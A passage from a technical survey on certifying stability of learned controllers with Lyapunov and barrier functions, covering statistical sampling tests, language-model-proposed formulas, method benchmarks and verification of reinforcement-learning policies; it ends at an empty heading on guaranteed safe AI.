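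The test doesn't protect against rare or deliberately chosen starting states. In twelve dimensions, a cube with 3 millionths of a box's volume has sides 35% as long as the box's, so a compact set of failing states could be that wide and still be compatible with the test. The result also concerns only convergence, and it doesn't make this quadrotor's V a certificate, because V still rises at some states.

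The sampling distribution can be hard to state. If someone uses gradient descent to move random initial test states into the estimated region, as *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* does with training states, the 3/n bound applies to the distribution the descent produces. That distribution may place almost no samples in parts of the region.

*Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* proves convergence for a small inner set by splitting it into boxes, and tests a larger learned set on samples. Together, the two sets covered on average 72.0% and 83.4% of the simulated region for a wheeled robot on two paths, and 19.1% for a planar quadrotor. The quadratic function that defines the inner set alone covers at most 11.3%, 4.0% and 0.0% in the same three cases, so most of the coverage has been tested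 on samples but not proved.

### Estimating the worst case from the largest samples

Finding no violations in a test sample shows that violations are rare, but a certificate requires the maximum of V' to be negative. *SCORE* estimates this maximum with extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. It needs formulas for f and V but uses sampling instead of a formal verifier.

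SCORE starts many random searches in the region between a small inner sublevel set and the level to be certified. Each search moves toward larger V', with some random noise added. SCORE then divides the final values into blocks, keeps the largest value of each block and fits an extreme value distribution to these maxima. The upper endpoint of the fitted distribution is the estimate of the true maximum. Refitting on resampled data gives an upper confidence limit for this endpoint. SCORE accepts the level if the limit is negative and the distribution fits the data well.

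This works because, near a smooth peak in N dimensions, the share of samples within z of the maximum is proportional to z^(N/2). The rate at which the highest sampled values become sparser therefore indicates the maximum.

The argument assumes that the searches have reached their long-run distribution, that the maximum is an isolated peak rather than a plateau, and that the blocks are large. A separate proof must cover the inner set. If no search visits a narrow peak, the sample will miss it, and the fit can still look perfect. The paper therefore calls the result a "conditional statistical certificate".

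On a reversed Van der Pol oscillator, an SOS program certified 95% of the region of attraction with a polynomial Lyapunov function V. Given the same V and a confidence level of 99%, SCORE accepted 83% of the region. It accepted 37% when V came from its own simpler fitting procedure.

SCORE also accepted a V for a system with 500 states at a nominal confidence of 99.99% within ten minutes, while none of the formal methods in the comparison got beyond 20 states in that time. But the system was linear, so the Lyapunov equation gives a global certificate without sampling. A nonlinear system with hundreds of states would be a much more convincing test. In high dimensions, the extrapolation is also sensitive to errors in the fit. With a quadratic peak and 500 states, the theoretical endpoint lies 250 times the distribution's scale above its location. If the top values thin out twice as fast in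 the fitted distribution as they really do, the estimated endpoint is only 125 times the scale above the location, and the algorithm may accept a V that rises somewhere.

### When the data mislead

A large data set may contain few independent samples. The 1,000 pendulum trajectories of Zhang and colleagues contain 160,000 states, but the starting state of each trajectory determines the rest. If V fell at every state of 1,000 such trajectories, the failure probability per start would be below 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Using 160,000 in the formula would give a far too optimistic bound of 0.002%.

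If a trajectory is cut off too early, a failure can be counted as a success. In example A, a trajectory that starts at 1.001 has only reached 1.06 at t = 2, but it goes to infinity at about t = 3.1. A test that accepts every trajectory still below 1.2 at t = 2 would accept this one. It is safer to count a success only when the trajectory enters a small set from which convergence is already proven, and to treat unfinished runs as failures.

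Near the equilibrium, noise can hide the sign of V'. Suppose a sensor reads the position every 0.05 seconds with an error of up to 0.001. Estimating the velocity from two successive readings then gives an error of up to 0.002/0.05 = 0.04. For V = x^2/2 in example A, the true V' is about -x^2 and the error in V' is up to 0.04|x|, so the sign is unreliable within about 0.04 of the origin. Sampling ten times as often makes the maximum velocity error ten times larger. Averaging over more readings helps if their errors are independent, but with a fixed amount of data, the decrease can't be confirmed in some neighborhood of the origin.

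The system may also change after the recording, for example when a robot picks up a load, a joint wears out, or an engineer retrains the policy. If the coefficient of x^3 in example A rises from 1 to 1.5, the region of attraction shrinks from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.82. Of the starts drawn uniformly from (-1, 1), 18% now diverge, although every earlier test from that interval succeeded. More data from the old system would not have helped, because it would only have tightened a bound for that system.

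## Having a language model propose the formula, and how all the methods compare

When the equations are known, V can also be a short formula. For the system

x1' = -6x1 + 2x2, x2' = 2x1 - 6x2 - 2x2^3,

Fu, Li and You (2026), in *SLyM*, used a language model to find V = x1^4 + x2^4. Its derivative is

V' = -24x1^4 + 8x1^3 x2 + 8x1 x2^3 - 24x2^4 - 8x2^6.

The two mixed terms add up to at most 8(x1^4 + x2^4), so V' ≤ -16(x1^4 + x2^4), and every trajectory converges to 0. The simpler function x1^2 + x2^2 also works. Unlike most proofs for a neural V, this one holds on the whole plane, including near the equilibrium.

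People can also read a formula. Each term in a pendulum's energy, for example, has a physical meaning. The same formula also works for any mass and length, whereas a network trained for one pendulum may need retraining for another.

Choosing the terms is the hard part. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and gradient descent can't change a squared term into a logarithm. A language model can suggest terms, and a wrong suggestion does no harm as long as a reliable checker rejects it.

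### Starting from V and generating the system

To train a model to turn systems into Lyapunov functions, one needs many solved examples, but for most systems nobody knows a Lyapunov function. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, therefore worked backward. They chose V first and then generated a system that it certifies. A small example shows the steps:

1. Choose a V that is positive away from 0 and grows without limit, such as V = x1^2 + 2x2^2. Its gradient is (2x1, 4x2).
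2. Take the negative gradient and multiply each coordinate by a random square. With 1 and x2^2, this gives (-2x1, -4x2^3).
3. Add a random multiple of a vector perpendicular to the gradient, which leaves V' unchanged. The vector (2x2, -x1) is perpendicular, and multiplying it by x1 gives (2x1 x2, -x1^2).
4. Simplify the sum.

The result is x1' = -2x1 + 2x1 x2, x2' = -x1^2 - 4x2^3, for which V' = -4x1^2 - 16x2^4. The training data reverse this order, with the system as input and V as output. Some of the random squares may be zero, so the procedure guarantees V' ≤ 0 but not convergence.

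Alfarano and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on a million polynomial systems with two to five equations. For each test system, the transformer wrote 50 candidate formulas, and a checker looked for a valid one among them.

Backward generation can bias the data in two ways. First, a careless recipe leaves clues to V in the system. If the system were just the negative gradient of V, for instance, the model could recover V by integration. If the perpendicular vectors all had length 1, factors of 1/|∇V| would remain in the equations and reveal V. Second, even without such clues, systems built from a random V differ from systems that arise in other ways. The table shows how much this difference matters, and how much it helped to add 300 random systems that an SOS program had solved. For these 300, the program had found only a weaker kind of function,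 which may be zero at points other than the equilibrium.

| Test systems | Backward data only | With 300 added examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generated backward | 100% | 99% |
| Random, with an SOS Lyapunov function | 73% | 83% |
| Random, with the weaker kind of function | 35% | 89% |

The added examples made up just 0.03% of the training data.

On random polynomial systems with two or three equations, the model found a valid V for 11.8%, compared with 1.1% for an SOS program that Alfarano and colleagues wrote. On random non-polynomial systems, a model trained on a broader mixture found one for 12.7%. Alfarano and colleagues removed only the systems with an unstable linearization, so many of the rest may have no global Lyapunov function, and the share of solvable systems that the models solved is unknown. The model also found a non-polynomial V for the system of Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo, which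 has no polynomial Lyapunov function.

On a set of small polynomial systems, the model solved 84%, while 25 first-year master's students, who each had 30 minutes for three systems, solved 9%. This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the set contained only systems that the SOS package SOSTOOLS can solve.

### Searching for a formula one system at a time

Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Analytical Lyapunov Function Discovery*, train a transformer from scratch without solved examples. The transformer generates candidate formulas, and a numerical search looks for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. Reinforcement learning then makes the transformer more likely to generate formulas like the best candidates. The conditions only have to hold in a region around the equilibrium. The method worked for systems with up to ten state variables and found some Lyapunov functions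 that were new to the control literature. Its drawback is that each new system requires its own training run.

One can also search the formulas systematically. Mitrai and Tang (2026), in *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery*, represent a formula as a tree whose nodes hold operators, variables and constants. Binary variables choose what each node holds, and constraints require V to be positive and to decrease from each state to the next along recorded trajectories. A mixed-integer solver then finds the best formula for a given tree depth. Whenever the solver finds a formula that fits the data, a separate step checks the conditions on the whole domain.

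Their main example is x1' = -x1 + 4x2, x2' = -x1 - x2^3. The solver reported that no tree with at most seven nodes satisfies the constraints on the data, a kind of negative result that a language model can't provide. With 15 nodes allowed, it found multiples of V = x1^2 + 4x2^2. To see why the 4 matters, write V = x1^2 + a x2^2, so that

V' = -2x1^2 + (8 - 2a) x1 x2 - 2a x2^4.

At a = 4 the mixed term vanishes, and V falls everywhere except at 0. For any other a, the mixed term makes V rise at some states close to the origin. When Mitrai and Tang asked for the formula with the fewest nodes, the solver returned a = 3.97, because the constants didn't affect the objective. With this value, V rises at some states within 0.008 of the origin. A verifier that leaves out a ball of radius 0.01 around the origin would accept this V.

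The solution is globally optimal only for the sampled data. With data from a trajectory lasting one time unit, the optimum was x1^2 + 2x2, which is negative for some states. A trajectory lasting five time units was enough to get the correct formula. The running time rose from 0.1 seconds with five data points to 206 seconds with 100, and both examples had only two states.

### Terms from a language model, coefficients from a convex program

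A single wrong coefficient can make a formula fail, and language models are not good at fitting numbers. SLyM therefore uses a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B (two billion parameters), only to propose the terms, and computes their coefficients with a convex program.

Fu and colleagues apply this to x1' = x2, x2' = -x1 + x1^3/3 - x2, the system whose trajectories could leave the strip |x1| < √3 while V was still falling. The model reads the equations as text and proposes the terms x1^2, x1 x2 and x2^2. With unknown coefficients a, b and c,

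V' = 2a x1 x2 + b(x2^2 + x1 x2') + 2c x2 x2'.

At any given state, this is linear in a, b and c. At (1, 0), for example, x2' = -2/3 and V' = -(2/3)b, so b has to be positive. At (0, 1), V' = b - 2c, so c has to be larger than b/2. SLyM collects such inequalities, along with those for V > 0, at up to 2,000 random states and minimizes the total violation. It requires a small margin proportional to |x|^2 and skips states very close to the origin. After rescaling and rounding, the result is V = x1^2 + x1 x2 + x2^2, with

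V' = -(x1^2 + x1 x2 + x2^2) + (x1^3/3)(x1 + 2x2).

Minimizing V over the curve V' = 0, as in example B, shows that V decreases along trajectories throughout the set V < 3 except at 0. The boundary of this set passes through the equilibria at (±√3, 0), so 3 is the highest possible level for this V. A previously published V for the system has eight terms, with coefficients such as 3.421 and 0.45219.

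If none of 50 proposals works, SLyM runs a local search that adds, removes or swaps one term at a time. Fu and colleagues trained the model on 30,000 known pairs, without their coefficients, and then on 820 more that the local search had found.

They tested the division of labor on 109 systems from the control literature and 600 synthetic ones. The table shows how many systems each model solved when it wrote the whole formula and when it only proposed terms, before any local search.

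| Model | Literature, whole formula | Literature, terms only | Synthetic, whole formula | Synthetic, terms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, no extra training | 47 | 78 | 64 | 126 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained on the 30,000 pairs | 73 | 85 | 153 | 297 |
| Transformer of Alfarano and colleagues | 41 | 59 | 141 | 263 |

Leaving the coefficients to the convex program helped every model, including the 2024 transformer, which had often proposed suitable terms with the wrong numbers.

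### A common test with 300 seconds per system

Fu and colleagues also ran the other main families of methods on the same systems. Each method had 300 seconds per system on the same machine, and every candidate was checked by the same pipeline. ANLC and Fossil train networks on counterexamples, LyZNet trains them on Zubov's equation, and findlyap is Alfarano and colleagues' SOS program.

| Method | Literature (109) | Synthetic (600) |
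|---|---|---|
| SLyM | 84% | 54% |
| SOSTOOLS | 62% | 29% |
| ANLC | 58% | 13% |
| findlyap | 47% | 15% |
| Fossil | 46% | 12% |
| LyZNet | 40% | 5% |
| 2024 transformer | 38% | 24% |

The SOS programs could not handle the 200 synthetic systems that aren't polynomial. On the other 400, SOSTOOLS solved 44% and SLyM 55%, a much smaller difference than in the overall figures.

Fu and colleagues, who ran this test, also invented the winning method, and several of their choices favor it. The synthetic systems come from the same kind of generator as SLyM's training data. They removed exact duplicates, but the model still had an advantage on familiar types of system. Training on the 30,000 pairs raised the number of synthetic systems solved from 126 to 297, but the number of systems solved from the literature rose only from 78 to 85.

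The results on systems from the literature are therefore more informative. Even without extra training, Qwen3.5-2B solved 78 of these systems, while SOSTOOLS solved 68. Its original training data may have included some of them, along with their Lyapunov functions. Reordering and rescaling the variables barely changed SLyM's score, so the score doesn't depend on the exact notation, though a model could still recognize a textbook system after these changes.

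The time limit disadvantages methods that train a network for each system. SLyM was trained once, beforehand, and those 7.4 hours on a graphics processor don't count toward the limit. LyZNet needed well over 300 seconds even for example B, so its low scores here are little evidence of what it can do in half an hour. The time limit doesn't explain SOS's results, since SOS reached its synthetic total within three seconds.

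Certifying a larger region also doesn't improve a method's score on the test, so LyZNet gains nothing there by trying to certify nearly the whole region of attraction. Fu and colleagues report that their V for the system above is valid on the disc x1^2 + x2^2 ≤ 2.2. That check alone proves convergence only from the set V < 1.1, because the minimum of V on the edge of the disc is 1.1. The level we computed, 3, certifies 2.7 times the area, but both results would get the same score.

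Success in this test may not prove convergence, because the pipeline combines formal checks with dense sampling and numerical searches, and it requires only V' ≤ 0.

In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) checked the results of five earlier methods against the exact conditions. Together, the methods had solved 19 of 51 systems under their own conditions, some of which allowed numerical tolerances or left out a neighborhood of the origin. Only 11 of these results passed the exact check. Four of the other eight failed because the solver's answer was only "δ-satisfiable".

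Scores also depend heavily on the choice of systems. Fossil solved 46% of Fu and colleagues' literature set but only 8 of 49 systems (16%) in this comparison, even under its own conditions and with 40 minutes per system.

### Adding a proof assistant

Cao and colleagues' own method, LLM2Cert, also has a language model propose certificates, but accepts a certificate only with a proof that it satisfies the exact conditions. For each condition, the proof comes either from a solver such as dReal or from Lean, a proof assistant in which a small program checks every logical step. When a proof in Lean fails, a language model uses the error messages to try again.

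In one example, the state starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). The dynamics are

x1' = x2 + u0, x2' = -0.3x1 - 0.2(1 + cos x1)x2 - 0.1x1^3 + u1.

The model proposed the policy u0 = -x1/(1 + x1^2), u1 = -x2/(1 + x2^2) and the barrier function B = 1 - x1^2 - x2^2. The state can't leave the unit disc if B increases over time whenever the state is on the unit circle. Two of the four solvers don't support the cosine, dReal needs a bounded domain, and the fourth solver ran out of time. The third attempt at a proof in Lean succeeded with a simple argument. On the circle, the policy contributes at least 1 to the time derivative B', the coupling between the states at least -0.7, and the damping at least 0, so B' is at least 0.3.

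LLM2Cert solved 81 of 105 problems, which included Lyapunov functions, regions of attraction and safety problems like this one. In 63 of the 81, the first proposal succeeded without feedback. The solvers alone could check the certificates for all 41 polynomial systems among the 81, but for only 18 of the other 40, even with 15 minutes per condition. The remaining 22 needed Lean. Of the 51 systems that at least one earlier method supported, LLM2Cert solved 40, but it missed two that earlier methods had solved.

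### Frontier models choosing only the numbers

*Proof-Carrying Evolution* (Jain, Sanchez-Hurtado and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on spacecraft control. The models chose only the numbers in the controller and in V, whose forms were fixed. An evolutionary search mixed their proposals with random mutations and kept the best certified designs.

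On two problems with linear dynamics, docking and pursuing a moving target, Astra and Sol beat the standard classical methods in every run. Most of this lead disappeared when a classical optimizer chose the certificates for the same objective. The optimizer matched both models on docking, and on pursuit it beat Sol and came slightly behind Astra. On attitude control, no model detectably beat a standard evolutionary algorithm when it wrote roughly a fifth of the proposals. Opus detectably beat the algorithm when it wrote all of them, but a typical run of every search method did worse than a hand-tuned controller.

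These models ran at low reasoning effort, so the results may understate what they can do. Still, the results fit the pattern in SLyM's tests that a language model is most useful for choosing the form of V, and an ordinary optimizer can usually set the numbers.

The experiment also supports searching for the controller and the certificate together. In a docking test, a search that kept certified candidates found new certified designs in every run. A search that ignored certificates found none, and a later attempt to certify its 9,399 controllers succeeded for only two.

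### Which method to try first

For polynomial dynamics, SOS should come first, because it solves small problems in seconds and its answer is easy to turn into a proof. For other dynamics, a formula from a language model is now a sensible first attempt if it is then checked exactly. Neural networks take longer to compute, but they are worth using when the region has to be large or when the policy can still change.

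The numbers of states in the table are rough and based on the largest systems on which each method has worked. A method can fail on a difficult system with far fewer states.

| Dynamics | States | Guarantee wanted | Try first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, with a stable linearization | any | Convergence from a small neighborhood | Lyapunov equation, with a bound on the nonlinear terms |
| Polynomial | up to 10 | Proof on a region or the whole space | SOS with degree 2, then 4 and 6 |
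| Polynomial | 10 to 25 | Proof on a region | SOS with a quadratic V |
| Not polynomial | up to 10 | Proof, region may be small | Formula from a language model, checked by a solver or in Lean |
| Any known equations | 2 or 3 | Proof for most of the region of attraction | Network trained on Zubov's equation |
| Weakly coupled subsystems | up to 20 | Proof for a large region | One small Zubov network per subsystem |
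| Known, and the policy can still change | up to 8 | Proof for the new closed loop | Joint training on counterexamples, then a verifier such as alpha-beta-CROWN |
| Unknown coefficients, known list of terms | 2 or 3 | Proof for every model that fits the data | Fitted model with an error bound |
| Unknown, or too large for a verifier | any | Failures are rare from random starts | Tests of the finished controller on new trajectories |

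## Certifying a policy that reinforcement learning has already trained

Joint training cannot be used when the policy is already trained and must not change. Many of these policies come from reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, until its total cost is low. (Many authors use rewards, which are costs with the opposite sign.) This process isn't designed to make the policy easy to verify, so an engineer who wants a proof has to find a V for whatever closed loop results.

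The policy's value function J(x) is a natural candidate Lyapunov function, because it is the same kind of accumulated cost that Zubov's construction uses. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network to estimate J, so an estimate is often available without extra training. But reinforcement learning usually discounts future costs, and a discounted J can rise along trajectories that converge.

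### What discounting does to the value function

Let ℓ(x) be the cost of one step from state x under the policy, and let the discount factor γ lie between 0 and 1. J adds up the costs of all steps, with the cost k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k. Separating the first step from the rest gives J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(next x), and therefore

J(next x) - J(x) = -ℓ(x)/γ + ((1 - γ)/γ) J(x).

Without discounting, γ = 1, the last term vanishes, and J falls by exactly the cost of the step. With discounting, the last term is positive, and J falls only if

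ℓ(x) > (1 - γ) J(x).

The right side is a weighted average of all present and future costs, because the weights (1 - γ)γ^k add up to 1. J therefore falls after the present step if that step's cost is above this average, and rises if it is below. If a trajectory costs 1 in the first step, 3 in the second and nothing afterwards, J rises from 2.5 to 3 after the first step with γ = 0.5, but falls from 3.7 to 3 with γ = 0.9.

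Whether J decreases also depends on the choice of cost. If the cost of balancing a pendulum depends only on its angle, it is zero whenever the pendulum passes through the upright position, even at high speed, and J grows by a factor of 1/γ in that step.

### A linear example with a known answer

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, illustrate the problem with the system next x = 2x + u and the cost x^2 + u^2. The optimal policy is linear and J has the form Px^2. Inserting this into the equation for J gives

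γP^2 - (5γ - 1)P - 1 = 0 and next x = 2x/(1 + γP).

| Discount factor γ | P | Factor by which x changes per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.24 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 3.56 | 0.72 |
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 1.38 |

The closed loop is stable exactly when γ is above 1/3. Below that, future costs are discounted so heavily that the optimal policy uses too little control to keep the state from growing.

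J is a valid Lyapunov function for every γ above 1/3, because Px^2 falls whenever x shrinks. This argument uses the exact closed loop, but a method for more complicated systems has to work with rougher information, such as the bounds that each step costs at least x^2 and that the discounted J is at most the undiscounted one, 4.24x^2. With these bounds, J certainly falls if x^2 > (1 - γ) · 4.24x^2, which means γ > 0.764. The standard construction, which Postoyan and colleagues published in 2017, also replaces ℓ/γ with the smaller ℓ in the equation for the change in J, and so proves stability only for γ > 0.809.

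That construction adds a quadratic residual to J and finds its coefficients with a semidefinite program. In this example, the best residual is close to zero because every state except 0 already has a positive cost. If the cost ignores part of the state, such as the pendulum's speed, the residual matters because it can fall in steps where J rises.

### Letting V rise for a few steps

Long and colleagues also relax the decrease condition. V may rise from one step to the next, as long as a weighted average of its next M values is below its present value:

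(σ1 V(x1) + ... + σM V(xM))/M < V(x).

Here x1 to xM are the next M states, and the weights σ are nonnegative and average at least 1, so V must be lower than V(x) in at least one of those states. The same holds from that later state, so V keeps reaching lower values, and the state cannot move far in the M or fewer steps between them.

For example, let each step take the state (a, b) to (2b, 0.3a), and let V = a^2 + b^2. From (0, 1) the state moves to (2, 0) and then to (0, 0.6), so V goes from 1 to 4 to 0.36. Any two steps multiply the state by 0.6, so the condition holds everywhere with M = 2 and the weights 0 and 2.

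For two steps and fixed weights that average 1, this is just the ordinary decrease condition for

W(x) = V(x) + (σ2/2) V(next x).

In the example, W = 1.09a^2 + 5b^2, which falls at every step. The relaxed condition therefore doesn't make more systems certifiable, but it can certify a system with a simpler V.

For the linear system above, Long and colleagues report that using two steps with weights 1.54 and 0.46 lowers the bound on γ from 0.809 to 0.623, and that longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. These figures are doubtful because one of the matrix conditions has a sign that contradicts the proof. As printed, the conditions would also certify γ = 0.2 with weights 0.4 and 1.6, even though the state then grows by 38% per step. With the sign reversed, the weights 1.54 and 0.46 certify only discount factors above 0.974.

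### Neural policies with a learned residual

For neural policies, Long and colleagues keep the learned value function J and train a network φ as the residual:

V(x) = |J(x) - J(0)| + |φ(x) - φ(0)| + 0.01|x|^2.

A second network sets the weights σ for each state. It can put all the weight on the step where V is lowest, so the condition only requires V to be lower at some point within the next M steps. Long and colleagues require it to be at least 2% lower, and they train both networks to reduce violations on simulated trajectories.

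They tested this on a pendulum from Gymnasium and a cart-pole from the DeepMind Control Suite, two collections of simulated tasks. In both, the policy first has to swing the pole up. The policies came from three common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC. In separate experiments, they trained the policy together with V.

| Task | State variables | Policy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
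| Pendulum swing-up, Gymnasium | 2 | Already trained (PPO, SAC, TD-MPC) | No violation at 10,000 sampled states, M = 15 |
| Cart-pole swing-up, DeepMind Control | 4 | Already trained (SAC, TD-MPC) | No violation at 1,000,000 sampled states, M = 20 |
| Pendulum with a stronger motor | 2 | Trained together with V | Formal proof, M up to 3 |
| Path tracking | 2 | Trained together with V | Formal proof, M up to 3 |
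| 2D quadrotor | 6 | Trained together with V | Formal proof, M up to 3 |

So they did not formally verify any of the already trained policies. If the test states were independent, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of the pendulum's states and 0.0003% of the cart-pole's violate the condition. The tests also excluded a ball around the target, with radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart-pole, because such policies often settle near the target instead of exactly on it. The PPO policy for the cart-pole failed from some starting states, so it could not be certified as stable over the full state space.

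A long horizon also makes the certificate less informative. If M is large enough for every trajectory to get close to the target, even V = |x|^2 passes, and the test is little more than a simulation. Formal verification also gets harder, because the verifier has to bound up to M successive applications of the closed loop. Long and colleagues therefore stopped at M = 3 and used fixed weights for the jointly trained policies. Going from M = 1 to M = 3 roughly doubled the pendulum's certified area, from 43 to 90, but increased the quadrotor's certified volume by only 10%.

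### Bounding a fixed network inside a convex program

Formal proofs exist for finished policies, but only for small networks. One approach replaces each neuron with inequalities that its input and output always satisfy, and adds these to a semidefinite program that searches for the Lyapunov function V.

In the closed loop next x = 1.5x - tanh(x), the policy is a single neuron. For inputs between -v and v, tanh(x) lies between αx and x, with α = tanh(v)/v. The next state therefore lies between 0.5x and (1.5 - α)x, so V = x^2 decreases if α is above 0.5, which holds for v below 1.915. The proof covers the whole region of attraction because ±1.915 are equilibria.

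Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write this kind of bound as the quadratic inequality (w - αv)(v - w) ≥ 0 for a neuron with input v and output w. They multiply each neuron's inequality by a nonnegative number, much like an SOS multiplier, and search for these numbers together with a quadratic V.

Their policies had two layers of 32 tanh neurons each and came from policy gradient training, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The only change they made for the later proof was to set the network's offsets to zero, which makes the target an equilibrium. They certified an ellipse for a pendulum with two states and an ellipsoid for a vehicle model with four. The proof for the vehicle also covers a class of steering actuator errors of up to 10%.

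The bounds are loose because the program treats the neurons as independent. Two neurons with the same input have the same output, but the inequalities allow their outputs to differ by up to (1 - α)|v|. Inequalities for the slope of tanh remove some of this slack. Yin and colleagues used them to relate each neuron's outputs at successive times. The volume of the vehicle's certified region then grew by a factor of about 1.9, the square root of the ratio of the determinants they report.

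*Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) instead uses SOS programs, which allow a V of higher degree and represent polynomial dynamics exactly. It proves global stability for an oscillator whose policy has two layers of two neurons, although this oscillator is also stable without a controller. The same analysis with a linearized model and a bound on the cubic term proved stability only within a disc of radius 0.2.

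A three-state system that is unstable without control was a better test. Its policy had five layers of five tanh neurons, and the certified region was close to the true one. For a pendulum with a network of the same size, the certified region was larger than the one an earlier method found, while the method of Yin and colleagues found none. Stability could also be proved for every pendulum length from 0.2 to 0.8 meters, but over a smaller region.

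If the nonlinearity is max(0, v), there is no need for approximate bounds. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, uses three conditions that describe the output w exactly:

w ≥ 0, w ≥ v, w(w - v) = 0.

V may also depend on the neurons' outputs, which makes it a piecewise polynomial function of the state. With ten states, Korda's program certified a network with one layer of 500 neurons in 59 seconds and a network with 30 layers of 20 neurons in 16 seconds. These networks had random, scaled weights, and the systems they controlled were linear, so the results are weak evidence about trained policies. But the program certified every stable system that Korda generated and rejected every unstable one.

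Korda also proved that no algorithm can decide, for every linear system with such a network as its controller, whether the closed loop is globally asymptotically stable. Mathematicians had already proved this for linear systems whose state variables are clamped between -1 and 1. Two neurons can reproduce the clamp, since

clamp(x) = max(0, x + 1) - max(0, x - 1) - 1,

so the result carries over to networks. It follows that no formula can tell us in advance which polynomial degree will be enough, though a search can still succeed on any particular policy.

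Local proofs with these programs need an additional check. Detailleur, Ducard and Onder (2025), in *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, point this out with the unstable system next x = 2x on the interval |x| ≤ 1/2. The function V = (x^2 - 4)^2/5 is never negative, and

V(x) - V(2x) = 4.8x^2 - 3x^4,

so V falls everywhere on the interval except at 0. It passes the conditions of the local program, although its peak is at 0 and the state moves away from there. Earlier versions avoided this error with a second program that looks for a sublevel set of V inside the interval. Detailleur and colleagues instead search for V and a forward invariant set together, starting from the linearized system.

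They tested their method on a two-state system with a network that imitates model predictive control, which solves an optimization problem at every step. The network had two layers of five neurons, plus two more neurons to limit the action. After training, they made the smallest change to the output layer's weights and offsets that would make the target an exact equilibrium. The certified region includes states where the original optimization problem has no solution.

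| Work | Policy network | States | Origin of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 2 layers of 32 | 2 and 4 | Reinforcement learning |
| Newton and Papachristodoulou | 2 layers of 2; 5 layers of 5 | 2; 2 and 3 | Trained controllers |
| Korda | 1 layer of 500; 30 layers of 20 | 10 | Random |
| Detailleur and colleagues | 2 layers of 5, plus 2 neurons | 2 | Imitation of an optimizer |

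### Adding a Lyapunov term to the training

An engineer who can still repeat the training can also add a penalty for violations of the decrease condition. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, add such a penalty to SAC and PPO. They train a network L(x, u) alongside the policy, and the policy pays a penalty proportional to

max(0, (L(next x, π(next x)) - L(x, u))/Δt + μ),

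where Δt is the length of a time step and μ is the desired rate of decrease.

L takes the action as an input so that training can reuse data from older versions of the policy. The recorded action u may differ from what the current policy would do, but training evaluates L at the next state using the current policy's action, π(next x). Earlier methods that learned a Lyapunov function directly needed fresh data after every change to the policy.

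On the Gymnasium pendulum, the modified SAC reached the highest reward in the fewest steps, averaged over ten random seeds. In a sample run, it settled closer to upright than the other methods. On a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables, the modified PPO learned faster than an earlier Lyapunov-based method and followed the sample path more accurately than either that method or ordinary PPO.

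These experiments show that the penalty can improve training, but they don't prove stability. The pendulum's L still rose at some states along the simulated trajectories. Even if it hadn't, the loss covers only sampled transitions, so L could rise elsewhere. Gill and Constantiescu propose to train with μ > 0 and then check stability with μ = 0, but the function L = 0 passes that second check for any policy. They acknowledge that the method lacks stability guarantees. The extra term may still produce policies that are easier to certify with another method.

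### What a larger agent would require

Every formal proof in this section concerns a small network that receives the full state of a known system and has a known target. For larger agents, the state may be only partly observable, and the system or the target may be unknown.

A designer who knows the right target can put an equilibrium there by setting the offsets to zero or adjusting the output layer. If nobody knows what the agent steers toward, the search for a Lyapunov function can't start until someone finds a candidate target, but one can still look for an invariant set.

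Yang and colleagues' proof for a quadrotor that estimates its state from lidar assumed noise-free sensors. If the estimate has a bounded error, the decrease condition needs a margin to cover it. When, for instance, the policy in example A acts on an estimate that is wrong by at most 0.1, V' for V = x^2/2 is at most -x^2 + x^4 + 0.1|x|, which is negative for |x| between about 0.101 and 0.945. The proof for example A then covers slightly fewer starting states than before and shows convergence only to within about 0.101 of 0.

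Dean and colleagues derived a similar margin for barrier functions. Dawson and colleagues, who describe this margin, knew of no published method in 2022 for learning barrier functions that satisfy the stricter condition.

When a policy relies on camera images, even a bound on the state estimator's error is hard to establish, because no formula gives the image that belongs to a state. Testing the estimator on labeled images gives only a statistical bound. If the error stays below the limit on 10,000 independent test images, we can say with 95% confidence that it exceeds the limit on at most 0.03% of images. At 20 images per second, the chance of at least one larger error within a minute could then be as high as 36%. One such error may not make the system fail, but a proof that relies on the bound would no longer apply.

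A policy that works in a simulator can fail on the machine because of delays, sensor errors, actuator limits or forces that the model leaves out. A certificate can allow for such differences if they have a known bound, as in the proofs for steering errors and pendulum lengths. Dawson and colleagues also describe methods that start from a certificate for the simplified model and use data from the real system to learn a correction. In one study, which used a second simulation in place of the real robot, this kept a walking robot with 14 state variables stable after its links became heavier. In a hardware test covered by the survey, a mobile robot used learned certificates to navigate among unknown obstacles. A successful run supports the model but doesn't prove that its error bound holds everywhere.

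Long and colleagues have not applied their method to humanoid robots or dexterous hands, which have far more variables than the systems that formal verifiers have handled.

**Memory.** If a policy remembers earlier observations, its memory is part of the closed loop's state. Detailleur and colleagues proved that their SOS method can represent recurrent networks, the usual kind with memory, but neither of their examples was a trained recurrent policy. The size of the program is a serious obstacle. With 2 physical variables and 256 memory variables, a general polynomial of degree 4 needs a Gram matrix with 33,670 rows.

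### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

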